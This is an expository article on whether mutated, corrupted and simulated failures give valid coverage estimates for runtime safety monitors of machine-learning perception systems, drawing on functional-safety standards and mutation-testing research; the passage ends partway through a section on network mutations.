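# Whether mutated, corrupted and synthetic failures represent real machine-learning failures

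## Coverage figures for monitors, and why failures are manufactured

A monitor is a component that tracks a machine-learning model at run time and raises an alarm when it classifies an output as unsafe to use. Engineers put monitors into driver assistance systems, aircraft landing aids and industrial robots because nobody can prove in advance that a trained neural network will be right on every input. A simple way to rate a monitor is by the share of the model's failures it catches, where a failure is an output that is wrong in a way that matters for safety. Failures in real use are rare and hard to collect, so developers usually measure this share on synthetic failures, which they produce deliberately by altering the network, corrupting its input images or staging scenes in a simulator. A natural failure occurs on unmodified input from the intended use, with a network that nobody altered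 to make it fail. A detection rate measured on synthetic failures is useful for safety only to the extent that it carries over to natural ones.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a car has a forward-facing camera and a neural network that draws a box around every pedestrian. A monitor runs beside the network, and the monitor's supplier says it catches 97% of injected failures, which are failures that the supplier's own engineers provoked. The car maker wants to use 97% in its safety case as the share of dangerous misses that the monitor will catch on the road.

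Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, attached a monitor to an existing pedestrian detector in CARLA, a driving simulator. They required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 hard scenes, with rain, glare, fog and street furniture partly hiding the pedestrian, the detector broke this rule 31 times, and the monitor raised the alarm in 29 of those runs, or 93.5%. With only 31 failures, the exact 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang also generated the monitor from the same rule they used to count failures, so some of the agreement was built in. In both runs the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, which the rule didn't cover. If mislabelled pedestrians make up a larger share of failures on real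 roads than in the simulator, the monitor will catch less than 93.5% of failures there.

### What a monitor reads

In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) distinguish monitors built into the model from external ones, which may use the model's input, internal activations or output.

The easiest signal to obtain is confidence, the score that the detector gives to each box. A low score is a reason for caution, but a high one proves little, because networks can be confidently wrong. A missed pedestrian is a harder problem, because there is no box and therefore no score. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, call these silent failures, since the detector returns an empty result without warning.

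Another signal is distance from the training data. The developer stores the network's internal activations for the training images. At run time, the monitor computes how far the new image's activations are from the stored ones (a common choice is the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour). A large distance suggests that the image is unfamiliar, but unfamiliarity is only a rough proxy for error, since a model can process an unfamiliar image correctly and get a familiar one wrong.

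A monitor can also check whether two sources disagree. If the radar reports an obstacle 20 metres ahead and the camera network reports an empty road, at least one of them is wrong. But simple sensors reveal little about what an object is. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a laser return cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for every return would be barely usable. Zimmermann and colleagues instead check for disagreement within the software. They compare the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model and treat a wide angle between the two as a sign that the detector has missed a person.

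Each signal suits some failures and is nearly useless for others. A distance score may be high in dense fog but low when the network misses a pedestrian in plain daylight. A monitor's detection rate is therefore an average over kinds of failure, and it depends on how often each kind occurs.

### Diagnostic coverage

Functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with protective functions that must work when equipment goes wrong, has a standard measure for the share of failures caught. Diagnostic coverage is the rate of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures:

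$$\mathrm{DC} = \frac{\lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_{D}} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i c_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

Here λ_i is the rate of dangerous failure mode *i*, usually per hour of operation, and c_i is the share of those failures that the diagnostics catch. IEC 61508, the field's basic standard, grades coverage as low from 60% to below 90%, medium from 90% to below 99%, and high at 99% or above.

The weights greatly affect the coverage figure. Suppose a brake-pedal sensor has three dangerous failure modes: a broken wire and a short circuit, each at 10 failures per billion hours, and a slow drift at 80. A diagnostic circuit catches every broken wire, every short and a quarter of the drifts, so its coverage is (10 + 10 + 20) / 100, or 40%. An engineer who injected the three faults equally often on a test bench would record 75%, because drifts, which make up 80% of the sensor's dangerous failures, would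 be only a third of the injected faults.

Engineers can get the proportions right for hardware because physical parts break in a limited number of ways, and manufacturers collect statistics on how often they do. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), refers readers to existing standards for lists of hardware fault models, which also apply to the chip that runs a neural network. TR 5469 also mentions altering individual weights as a proxy for hardware faults, and the classical ratio still makes sense for that purpose.

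When the chip works perfectly but the network still misses a pedestrian, functional safety would class the miss as a systematic failure, one that follows deterministically from a cause and goes away only when someone changes the design or the process behind it. The same image and weights produce the same miss every time, so the network has no failure rate of its own. The rate depends on how often such images occur on the road, which changes with the city, the season and the hour while the weights stay fixed.

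There is also no list of possible failures to work from. In conventional software, an engineer can go through the specification and ask how each requirement might fail. With a trained network, the choice of training data takes the place of the specification, as TR 5469 notes, so there are no individual requirements to go through. Engineers can't work backwards from faults to dangerous images either. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) argues that most faults have no direct counterpart in the space of inputs, and that the inputs that trigger them are hardest to find when they lie within the intended operating conditions and resemble the training data.

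Coverage for a monitor can still mean the share of dangerous failures detected, with each kind weighted by how often it occurs in use. But someone has to estimate those weights (the failure mix) from data. The statistical route in TR 5469 rests on the explicit assumption that the test data are distributed much like the production data. The same passage recommends adding extra cases of rare but serious events, in proportion to their risk. That is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but the detection rate on the enriched set no longer estimates the rate in use unless the analyst corrects for the extra cases.

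### Faults and failures

A fault is a defect in the training data, the training program or the trained network. Suppose the people who labelled the training images skipped pedestrians standing partly behind parked cars. The network learns from these wrong labels to ignore such people, so the car has the defect from the day it leaves the factory. (TR 5469 lists incorrect labels among the primary causes of errors in learning.) The failure happens later, when a child steps out between two parked cars and the network doesn't detect the child. It might never happen in a town without street parking.

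Now suppose that the labels are right, the training program has no bug and the network does well on test images, but it misses a man in a wheelchair. This failure is as serious as the other one, yet nobody can point to a fault. The miss is clear, but the claim that the training data was defective because it held too few wheelchair users is hard to support without a specification of how many it should contain. TR 5469 notes that the safety goal may be to detect all pedestrians on the road, and that it is difficult to write down everyone this includes.

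A figure for a monitor's coverage on the road has to count both misses. It therefore differs from the share of injected faults that the monitor detects, because the failure to detect the wheelchair user did not begin with a fault that anyone could have injected.

### False alarms

A coverage figure is meaningful only alongside a false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs on which the monitor raises an alarm. A monitor that raises an alarm on every frame has 100% coverage but is useless. Most monitors compute a score and compare it with a threshold, and moving the threshold to catch more failures also produces more false alarms. The supplier of the pedestrian monitor could reach 97% coverage with a score that distinguishes failures from correct outputs quite poorly, by choosing a threshold that triggers alarms often enough.

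When failures are rare, even a false alarm rate that looks low can make a monitor unusable. Suppose the detector fails on one frame in 10,000, and the monitor has 97% coverage and a 5% false alarm rate. In a million frames, about 28 hours of driving at ten frames a second, the monitor catches 97 of the 100 failures and raises about 50,000 false alarms, roughly one every two seconds. That many alarms would make the monitor itself a hazard if the car braked for each one.

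Zimmermann and colleagues set their monitor's threshold at a 5% false alarm rate on a benchmark of separate photographs. The detector then found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, against 64.3% over all the images. This large improvement describes the detector's performance on accepted images, but readers can easily mistake it for the share of failures caught. Yang and Wang counted no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs with clear visibility, which puts the true rate below 3.6% per run with 95% confidence. The false alarm rate on the 69 hard scenes that the detector handled correctly would be more informative, because fog or glare might set off the monitor without cause.

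*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) evaluates a monitor with three quantities. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains compared with a perfect model, and availability cost is the loss in the system's ability to do its job. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model, so the gain divided by that sum is a kind of coverage weighted by harm. If every missed error counts the same and false alarms reduce only availability, this ratio equals the ordinary detection rate. All three quantities are averages over the situations that the system meets in operation. Guerin and colleagues assume for their experiments that the test data represent those situations, and they warn that in practice such a claim would need strong justification.

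### Why developers manufacture failures

Developers could measure a monitor's coverage on natural failures if they had enough of them. To claim coverage above 97% at 95% confidence, a developer would need the monitor to catch 99 independent natural failures without a miss. At one failure per 10,000 frames, those 99 failures would be spread across about a million frames, and someone would have to label the frames to find them because the failures are silent. The result also may not hold after the network is retrained. Reproducible faults from real projects are scarce too.

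The standards accept manufactured evidence, with conditions. The British catalogue lists ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the original TR 5469, as current since 8 January 2024. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It advises developers of monitors to consider which faults a monitor detects and how different monitors perform on benchmarks. It also encourages fault injection and says claims from simulation should be supported by evidence, such as a correlation with the real world. Its planned companion, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. The German standards body, DIN, lists Part 1 as a project under *Artificial intelligence*. That part will contain the requirements and is for use with existing functional safety standards. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence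 — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

Developers manufacture failures in four main ways. Mutation makes a small change to the training data, the training program or the trained network, such as removing a layer, and then runs the altered network on ordinary images. Corruption suites use algorithms to add noise, blur or fog to existing photographs at graded severities. Simulated weather adds rain, fog or low sun to an artificial scene, which a virtual camera then photographs. Generated edge cases are unusual images or scenes that a search procedure or a generative model produces, often specifically to make the detector fail. The last three methods change the input rather than the network. The supplier's 97% could rest on any of the four, or on a mix in proportions that the supplier chose.

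## What it means for a synthetic failure to represent a real one

The car maker can use the supplier's 97% only if the injected failures represent the misses that the pedestrian detector will make on the road. Engineers use "represent" for at least five different relations between synthetic and natural failures:

- Resemblance: they look alike to a person, as images, as code or as outputs.
- Shared cause: the same kind of fault or condition produces them.
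- Same ranking: they put models or monitors in the same order, from best to worst.
- Same triggers: the same inputs expose them.
- Same detection rate: a given monitor catches the same share of them.

A coverage figure needs the same detection rate, and none of the other four relations guarantees it.

Failures can look alike but have different causes. Suppose an engineer deletes a layer from the pedestrian detector, and the altered network misses a man in a wheelchair in clear daylight. The unaltered network misses him too, because its training data included few wheelchair users. In both cases, the screen shows the same sharp picture with no box around the man.

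Even when a synthetic failure has the same cause as a real one, the two may favor different monitors. Suppose a pedestrian detector's training data lacks labels for people behind parked cars, and an engineer imitates this by deleting 30% of all pedestrian labels at random. Missing labels make the network miss pedestrians in both cases, but the random deletions lower its scores for pedestrians in general, so a monitor that looks for scores just under the reporting threshold does well. The real omissions train the network to classify people behind cars as background with high confidence, and a monitor that uses a second vision model may do better. The right kind of cause can also be hard to inject. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) found that existing mutation operators could fully reproduce only 20% of the faults in the benchmarks it examined, or 43% when it excluded two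 collections that the mutation tool was poorly suited to.

Monitors can also keep the same ranking when synthetic and real failures have different triggers. Three monitors might catch 95%, 90% and 80% of the failures on artificially noisy daytime images, and 60%, 50% and 35% of the failures on rainy nights. A buyer who only wants the best of the three could choose it using either set, even though the two sets have no failing scenes in common.

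Failures with the same triggers can still differ in how easy they are to detect. Suppose an altered network and the original miss the same 100 pedestrians. The altered network scores most of them just below the reporting threshold, and the monitor catches 90 of the misses. The original network scores most of them near zero, and the monitor catches 30.

Among the five relations, a later one can hold without an earlier one. Synthetic snow that looks wrong to people can still predict performance on real images well, while fog that people prefer can transfer poorly. Detection rates can also match by coincidence, and a new threshold or a retrained network may then make them differ. A shared cause or shared triggers give some reason to expect a match to last, but establishing the match requires natural failures.

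### Artificial faults that look real

Ordinary software allows a direct check of whether resemblance brings similar behaviour, because researchers can run the same tests on a real fault and an artificial one. Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing*, took 592 real faults from 15 open-source Java projects. They ran four tools on the corrected code and obtained about 2.6 million mutants, which are copies of a program with a small deliberate change. To measure how much each mutant looked like the real fault, they used BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts shared sequences of words or symbols. To measure how similarly the two behaved, they used the Ochiai coefficient, which compares the set of tests that fail on the real fault, F_B, with the set that fail on the mutant, F_M:

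$$\mathrm{Ochiai}(B,M) = \frac{|F_B \cap F_M|}{\sqrt{|F_B|\,|F_M|}}$$

The coefficient is 1 when exactly the same tests fail and 0 when the two sets have no test in common.

How closely a mutant looked like the real fault was almost unrelated to how closely it behaved like it, with correlations below 0.1. Mean behavioural similarity was 0.42 for the mutants that looked most like the real fault, 0.40 for those that looked least like it, and 0.41 for mutants picked at random.

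Synthetic faults can look realistic without behaving like real ones. The tool DeepMutation learned its changes from about 787,000 real bug fixes, yet it matched the behaviour of only 9.76% of the real faults studied. PiTest, which applies simple fixed rules such as replacing a condition with "true", matched 65.11%. DeepMutation produces fewer mutants, but when Ojdanic and colleagues limited the other tools in the comparison to the same number, they still matched between 42% and 45%. DeepMutation tended to replace too much code at once, which made its faults easy for tests to catch.

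Knowledge of the particular fault seems to help more. The tool IBIR uses bug reports to decide where to inject faults. In its original evaluation, *IBIR* (2020), 100 injections were enough to produce at least one mutant with a similarity above 0.5 for more than half of the targeted faults. Many of the other injected faults behaved quite differently from their targets.

Across all four tools, 417 of the 592 real faults had at least one exact behavioural match, meaning a mutant that failed exactly the same tests. Matching considers only whether each test fails, not how. When Ojdanic and colleagues inspected about 4,000 exact matches by hand, roughly 2.8% appeared to fail in a different way from the real fault. But only 2% to 3% of the mutants were exact matches. A detection rate is an average over the whole synthetic set, so it depends mostly on the mutants that were not exact matches.

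Ojdanic and colleagues also distinguish between using mutants to write tests and using them to rate tests. A tester who writes new tests to detect mutants needs those tests to detect real faults too, which is the idea behind coupling. A tester who rates an existing test suite needs the mutants to be as hard to detect as the real faults. Suppose there are five tests, and only tests 1 and 2 detect the real fault. A mutant that only test 1 detects is a good target for a test writer, since any test that detects it also detects the real fault. But of the ten possible suites of two tests, seven detect the real fault and only four detect this mutant. If another mutant is detected by tests 1, 2 and 3, nine of the ten suites detect it. A tester using these mutants to estimate the detection rate would get 40% from the first and 90% from the second, when the real rate is 70%.

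A mutant often behaves differently from a real fault even when most of the tests that kill the mutant also expose the fault. Ojdanic and colleagues selected the mutants for which this share of tests was above 80%, and only 23% of those mutants had a behavioural similarity above 0.8.

### Injected faults and the faults that escape testing

Software fault injection, which plants bugs in a working system to test its protective mechanisms, is closer to the supplier's problem than mutation testing is. Its users want to know how a system will behave in operation, so they need to imitate residual faults, which survive the developers' testing and ship with the product. One application, online failure prediction, closely resembles a monitor because it uses a program to watch a running system for signs that it is about to fail. *Towards assessing representativeness of fault injection-generated Failure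 Data for Online Failure Prediction* presents injection as a remedy for the scarcity of failure data.

Researchers first tried to match the types of real faults. In *Field Studies on Resilience*, Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues classified 668 faults found after release in 12 open-source programs, including a text editor and the Linux kernel. The programmer had left something out in 64.2% of them, written wrong code in 33.1%, and added superfluous code in 2.7%. A tool that only alters existing expressions would therefore miss the most common type. An earlier study of database and operating-system code found similar proportions for these broad classes, and Duraes and colleagues suggest that injection experiments should follow them. However, matching the proportions of faults does not guarantee a realistic mix of failures, because one fault in a routine that runs every second can cause more failures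 than a hundred faults in rarely used code.

Natella (2011), in *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*, found that injected faults can be unrepresentative even when their types are common in real software. He injected more than 76,000 faults of common types into two database systems, MySQL and PostgreSQL, and RTEMS, an operating system for embedded devices. He then ran 50 of the developers' own test cases on each faulty version. He reasoned that a fault that made more than half of the test cases fail would have been caught before release. By that standard, 14.57% of the injected faults in MySQL, 23.13% in PostgreSQL and 72.23% in RTEMS were too easy to find. The file and function containing a fault significantly affected whether it was too easy to find, but the type of fault made no significant difference.

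RTEMS also had the most thorough test suite, which executed 96% of its code, against 76% for MySQL and 66% for PostgreSQL. Natella says this is why representative faults were harder to inject in RTEMS. Developers of perception networks probably also find and fix the obvious misses before release, and the better they do this, the less the remaining misses will probably resemble failures that an engineer can provoke at will.

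Natella's criterion can rule out an injected fault, but it can't show that the remaining faults behave like real residual faults, because he didn't compare the two. He did run a more demanding workload on 9,280 of the MySQL faults that had made at most three test cases fail, and only 2.44% caused a failure. These faults are therefore hard to find, but that is only one property of residual faults. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2013) proposes an automatic filter to remove unrepresentative faults. *PyResBugs* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and Liguori, 2025) collects Python bugs that escaped testing and pairs each with its corrected version, so that injection tools can imitate real examples.

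All of this work concerns faults, but a monitor has to detect failures. *Do Injected Faults Cause Real Failures?*, a case study of Linux, notes that researchers had studied whether injected faults were realistic, but whether those faults caused realistic failures remained an open problem.

Instead of injecting a fault, some engineers inject its presumed effect, such as an error code from a software library or a single flipped bit in its data. Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, examined how faults inside three widely used libraries affect the programs that call them. The faults corrupted more data than a flipped bit would. When a faulty library returned an error code, it had almost always corrupted data as well, so a mechanism that checks only error codes could pass a test with injected codes and still leave the corrupted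 data in place. The study's "actual" errors were also partly artificial, because they came from faults that Lanzaro and colleagues injected, with types chosen from field data.

A developer can make the same mistake when testing a monitor by deleting the network's box around a pedestrian to simulate a miss. The network's internal activations are still those of a correct detection. A monitor that reads activations then receives a mix of activations and output that a natural miss would not produce, so its detection rate on such cases is poor evidence of how well it detects real misses.

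### The coverage formula and its two errors

Suppose an analyst sorts dangerous failures into kinds. In use, kind *k* makes up a share p_k of the failures, and the monitor catches a share c_k of that kind. In the synthetic set the corresponding shares are q_k and c′_k. The coverage in the field, C, and the synthetic figure, S, are then

$$C = \sum_k p_k c_k, \qquad S = \sum_k q_k c'_k$$

The formula for C is the diagnostic coverage formula with failure rates turned into proportions. Researchers who injected faults to test fault-tolerant computers dealt with the same problem. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) linked the results of injection experiments to the process by which faults occur. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier and colleagues, 1999) estimated coverage by stratified sampling,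 which divides the possible faults and system activities into classes and samples from each.

The gap between the synthetic figure and the field coverage has two parts:

$$S - C = \underbrace{\sum_k (q_k - p_k)\,c'_k}_{\text{error of mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_k p_k\,(c'_k - c_k)}_{\text{error within kinds}}$$

The error of mix arises when the synthetic set contains the kinds of failure in the wrong proportions. The error within kinds arises when a synthetic failure is easier or harder to detect than a natural failure of the same kind. The following numbers are invented:

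| Kind of failure | Share of synthetic set (q) | Share in use (p) | Detection rate, synthetic (c′) | Detection rate, in use (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded images | 80% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 15% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Confident errors on ordinary scenes | 5% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Coverage on the synthetic failures is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30, or 88%. With the field mix and the same detection rates, coverage falls to 55%, so the error of mix is 33 percentage points. The monitor also catches only 85% of real degradation failures, which lowers field coverage to 53% and adds a 2-point error within kinds.

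That error is small only because degraded images are a fifth of the failures in use. The same ten-point drop on confident errors in ordinary scenes would have contributed 5 points. The split also depends on the order of the corrections. An analyst who corrects the detection rates before the mix would attribute 8 points to the error within kinds and 27 to the mix, though the total is 35 points either way.

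A wrong mix of failures can also reverse the ranking of two monitors. Suppose a second monitor catches 70% of every kind of failure, so its coverage is 70% on any mix. It ranks below the first monitor on the synthetic set, where the first catches 88%, but above it in use, where the first catches 53%.

A larger synthetic set doesn't reduce either error. With 10,000 independent synthetic failures, the 95% confidence interval around 88% would run from about 87.4% to 88.6%, but the field coverage would still be 53%. If a developer searches specifically for failures that the monitor misses, the synthetic figure may well be too low instead.

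An analyst who knows how common each kind of failure is in the field can remove the error caused by a different mix of kinds by reweighting the synthetic results, as long as the synthetic set includes every kind. Correcting the error within kinds requires natural failures of each kind, or a good reason to believe that the synthetic failures are as easy to detect as the natural ones.

Whether an error is one of mix or within kinds depends on how finely the analyst divides the failures. Even if Natella's injected faults had matched the field proportions of each type exactly, many would still have been too easy to find because of where they sat in the code. An analyst who sorts faults only by type would class this as an error within kinds. Sorting by location as well would turn much of it into an error of mix, which reweighting can correct. But finer kinds each contain fewer natural failures,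 so their shares and detection rates are harder to estimate.

### Counting inputs instead of failures

The formula assumes that every case in the synthetic set is a failure, but degraded images often aren't, because the network can still get them right. Suppose a developer adds artificial fog to 1,000 images, the monitor flags 900 of them, and the developer reports a detection rate of 90%. If the network is wrong on only 200 of the images and the monitor flags 170 of those, the monitor catches 85% of the failures.

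The false alarms are a bigger problem than the five-point discrepancy. The monitor raised 730 alarms on the 800 images that the network got right, a false alarm rate of 91%. It was slightly more likely to raise an alarm when the network was right than when it was wrong. Flagging 900 of the images at random would catch about 180 of the 200 failures, which is more than the monitor caught. The monitor detects fog, but its alarms on foggy images give almost no useful information about the network's errors.

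The gap could also have been much wider. The monitor flagged 900 of the 1,000 images, so it could have caught anywhere from 100 to all 200 of the failures. The reported 90% could therefore mean any coverage from 50% to 100%. The same problem arises with out-of-distribution detection, which flags unfamiliar inputs, whenever someone treats its success rate as coverage.

A protective mechanism can look worse than it is if its detection rate is calculated over every run with an injected fault. Lanzaro and colleagues found that a considerable number of their code changes had no noticeable effect, and a mechanism that raises no alarm in those runs hasn't missed anything. A mutated network also still gets many images right, so the rate should be calculated only over the images on which the network is dangerously wrong.

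## The coupling assumption in software testing and its transfer to machine learning

Developers who rate a monitor on mutated networks use a method from software testing, where mutation testing dates to the 1970s. Software testers had a similar problem, in that they wanted to know how many unknown bugs a set of tests would find but had few known bugs to try it on.

In mutation testing, a tester makes many copies of a program, plants one small error in each and counts how many of the faulty copies the tests expose. This three-line program decides whether a car should brake for an obstacle, given the distance in metres:

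```
def must_brake(distance):
    limit = 30
    return distance <= limit
```

One common mutation operator replaces a comparison sign with another. Here it could turn `<=` into `<`, and the resulting mutant differs from the original only at exactly 30 metres. Both versions pass a test that expects the car to brake at 10 metres and a test that expects it not to brake at 50 metres. A test that expects the car to brake at 30 metres kills the mutant, because the original passes and the mutant fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, excluding mutants that behave exactly like the original on every input, since no test could kill those.

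The tester learned from the surviving mutant that no test checked the boundary at 30 metres, which is useful to know even if no programmer would ever make this mistake. But using the mutation score to predict how many real bugs the tests will find requires two further assumptions.

Mutation testing rests on two assumptions, the coupling effect and the competent programmer hypothesis. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) described the coupling effect, that tests which uncover simple errors are in many cases "also effective in uncovering much more complex errors", and offered it as a way to save work. The competent programmer hypothesis is that a program written by a competent programmer who understood the task is at least "close" to right, even if it is wrong. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues) restricted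 the claim to programs by such programmers because no finite set of tests can prove an arbitrary program correct, since it could pass every test and still be wrong elsewhere.

If programmers make only small mistakes or combinations of them, and if tests that expose the small mistakes also expose the combinations, a tester can check a short list of simple mutants instead of an endless list of possible bugs.

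### Why one fault should rarely hide another

The coupling effect could fail if faults often masked each other, meaning that a test that exposes either fault alone passes when both are present. In *The Theory of Composite Faults*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce worked out how often masking should happen.

Suppose a program runs in two steps. Step *g* converts a radar echo into a distance, and step *h* converts the distance into a braking force. Each step contains a fault. On a certain test input, the fault in *g* produces a wrong distance, and the test notices because the final braking force is wrong. The fault in *h* masks this only if the faulty *h*, given the wrong distance, happens to return the right force. If *h* has *m* possible inputs and *n* possible outputs, there are n^m functions that could take its place. Requiring one particular output for one particular input leaves n^(m−1) of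 them, so the probability of masking is

$$\frac{n^{m-1}}{n^m} = \frac{1}{n}$$

If *h* can return 100 levels of braking force, the second fault hides the first fault in 1% of cases. If *h* can return only "brake" or "don't brake", this rises to 50%.

This calculation unrealistically treats every possible function as an equally likely mistake. Gopinath and colleagues point out that a mistake in a sorting routine may leave it sorting badly but won't turn it into a random shuffle. They argue that masking should still be rare for realistic mistakes, because a slightly wrong *h* usually gives the same output as the correct *h*, and the correct *h* had already let the wrong distance through to the test. They couldn't attach a probability to this argument, so they turned to data.

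One study of 25 open-source Java projects undid past code changes and kept the reversals that made a test fail. It then combined these reversals at random into 1,126 pairs. About 99.9% of the tests that had failed for one reversal alone still failed for the pair. In the largest project, the study combined up to 64 reversals at once. At 64, an average of 220 tests had failed for the separate reversals, and only three of those passed when all the reversals were combined. However, random changes to a large library are probably mostly in unrelated code, where they have little chance to interfere with each other.

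The theory also excludes faults that can't be separated into steps. A line that swaps two values, `x, y = y, x`, becomes `x, y = x, y` after two small edits, and now does nothing. Gopinath and colleagues treat this as a new fault because its behaviour doesn't follow from either edit alone. Their results therefore support the claim that tests which expose faults individually also expose their combination, but don't establish whether real bugs are combinations of simple faults.

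### Mutants and real bugs in ordinary software

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared how well test suites detect mutants and real faults. Their main subject was Space, a 5,905-line program from the European Space Agency with 38 real faults found during testing and use. They drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests each. On average, a suite detected 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults.

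Andrews and colleagues also used seven smaller programs in which engineers had planted faults by hand, aiming for realism. The average test suite caught between 90% and 99% of the mutants in these programs but only 63% to 93% of the planted faults, a gap of 6 to 34 percentage points depending on the program. On average, a real fault in Space made 14% of the available tests fail, against 3.5% for a planted one. Andrews and colleagues found a likely reason in the original description of the planted faults: about 38% of the candidates had been discarded as too easy to detect and another 18% as too hard. Human judgment had made the planted faults less representative of real ones than the mechanically generated mutants were, although Space was the only program with real faults.

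*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues) studied a much larger sample of 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. When developers fix a bug, they usually add a test that exposes it. If mutants are a good substitute for the bug, the new test should also kill a mutant that the older tests missed. This happened for 73% of the faults.

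That figure depends on a generous definition, which one extra mutant was enough to meet. It also depends partly on how much code the tests run. New tests that ran code no earlier test had reached killed 28 additional mutants on average. Those that ran no new code killed two on average, and about 40% of them killed none.

Just and colleagues inspected by hand the other 95 faults (27%), which had no coupled mutant. For 25, a stronger version of an existing operator would have helped, such as one that swaps two arguments in a function call. Another seven needed a new operator. They could find no suitable operator for the remaining 63. In 37 of those, the programmer had used a wrong or oversimplified algorithm. Developers had to rewrite or modify the algorithm to fix the bug, and no small edit to the corrected program would reproduce the mistake.

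Gay and Salahirad, in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, used a stricter standard. They applied 31 operators to the exact lines that developers had changed to fix 144 real faults, which gave the mutants the best possible chance of resembling the bug. A mutant counted as strongly coupled if all the tests that expose the real fault failed on it for the same reasons and no other test did. Of 32,002 mutants, 9.9% met this standard, 20.6% didn't compile, and 18.3% were not detected by any test. Of the 144 faults, 74 had at least one strongly coupled mutant.

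A single operator, which replaces a function's return value with another compatible value, produced 18,679 of the mutants, or 58%. It produced so many because it can be applied in many places in the code, but that doesn't indicate how often programmers return the wrong value. An overall detection rate would mostly measure how often tests catch this operator's mutants.

A larger test suite kills more mutants and finds more real bugs simply because it contains more tests. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) compared suites of the same size, using hundreds of real faults in C and Java programs, and found that the correlation between mutation score and real fault detection became weak. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so the rest added noise to the score. The suites with the highest scores still found significantly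 more real faults than random suites of the same size.

A monitor's false alarm rate plays much the same role as a test suite's size. A monitor that raises more alarms catches more synthetic failures and more natural ones, whether or not the two kinds have anything else in common. Comparing ten monitors with different false alarm rates may therefore show a strong correlation between the two detection rates that largely disappears when all ten have the same false alarm rate.

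### The same argument for a monitor

Suppose the supplier measured its 97% on mutated pedestrian detectors. Borrowed from software testing, the case for using that figure as coverage on the road has four premises:

1. Real failures come from small departures from a correct network.
2. Whatever detects simple departures also detects complex ones.
3. A monitor stands to failures as a test stands to faults.
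4. Coupling makes the detection rates equal.

Each could be false while the others are true. The man in the wheelchair is a hard case for all of them, because the detector misses him even though nobody altered the network and nobody can name a fault.

### Small departures from a correct network

The competent programmer hypothesis is about people who write code. Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, ask who the programmer is in machine learning. A data scientist writes a training program, but the program that runs in a car, for example, is the trained network, which an optimisation algorithm produced. They compare training to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and then revise the code until enough tests pass. In this comparison, the training algorithm is the programmer, the network is the program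 and the labelled training images are the tests.

Some common mutations then look strange. An engineer can duplicate a layer in a finished network, but training software follows a fixed procedure and would never duplicate one halfway through. Panichella and Liem don't regard changing the labels on training images as mutation testing, because it changes the tests and not the program. This objection is partly about terminology, though. People do mislabel images, and a network trained on wrong labels has a real fault whatever the technique is called.

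Their more serious objection is to the phrase "close to correct", because nobody can say how far a given network is from the correct one. Testers normally call a conventional program correct only if it passes all its tests. A network that fits its training data perfectly has probably memorised it and will do worse on new images, so developers deliberately avoid a perfect fit. A perfect score on separate test images wouldn't show that the network is correct either, because those images may leave out things that people care about.

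In the case of the man in the wheelchair, for example, the algorithm worked as it should on the images it had, and there was never a correct version of the detector for someone to damage. Panichella and Liem make the related point that biased data can cause discriminatory decisions even though no single data point reveals that the selection was biased.

A defender of mutation can reply that the origin of a failure doesn't matter if its effects are the same. In the study by Ojdanic and colleagues, the mutants that looked most like real bugs behaved barely more like them than the other mutants did, so a mutant doesn't need a realistic origin to be a useful stand-in.

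A defender can also create the missing mutation by removing training data. An engineer could collect thousands of images of wheelchair users, train a detector that finds them, then remove those images and train it again. The second network is a mutant of the first, and it misses wheelchair users for much the same reason as the detector in the car. This is probably the best reply, and it works for any gap in the data that somebody has thought of. But an engineer who has the images would use them to improve the detector before release. The remaining misses will tend to involve people and situations that nobody listed, so nobody will have written a mutation operator for them. They resemble the 63 faults for which Just and colleagues found no suitable operator.

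### Simple and complex changes to a network

In source code, a simple change is an edit to one symbol or statement, but neural networks have no such natural unit. Panichella and Liem note that training includes random steps, so two networks trained in the same way on the same data can differ in their weights and outputs even without mutation. Some neurons matter far more than others, so changing one neuron can have a large effect or almost none. Noise added to one pixel may go unnoticed until the engineer adds it in many places at once.

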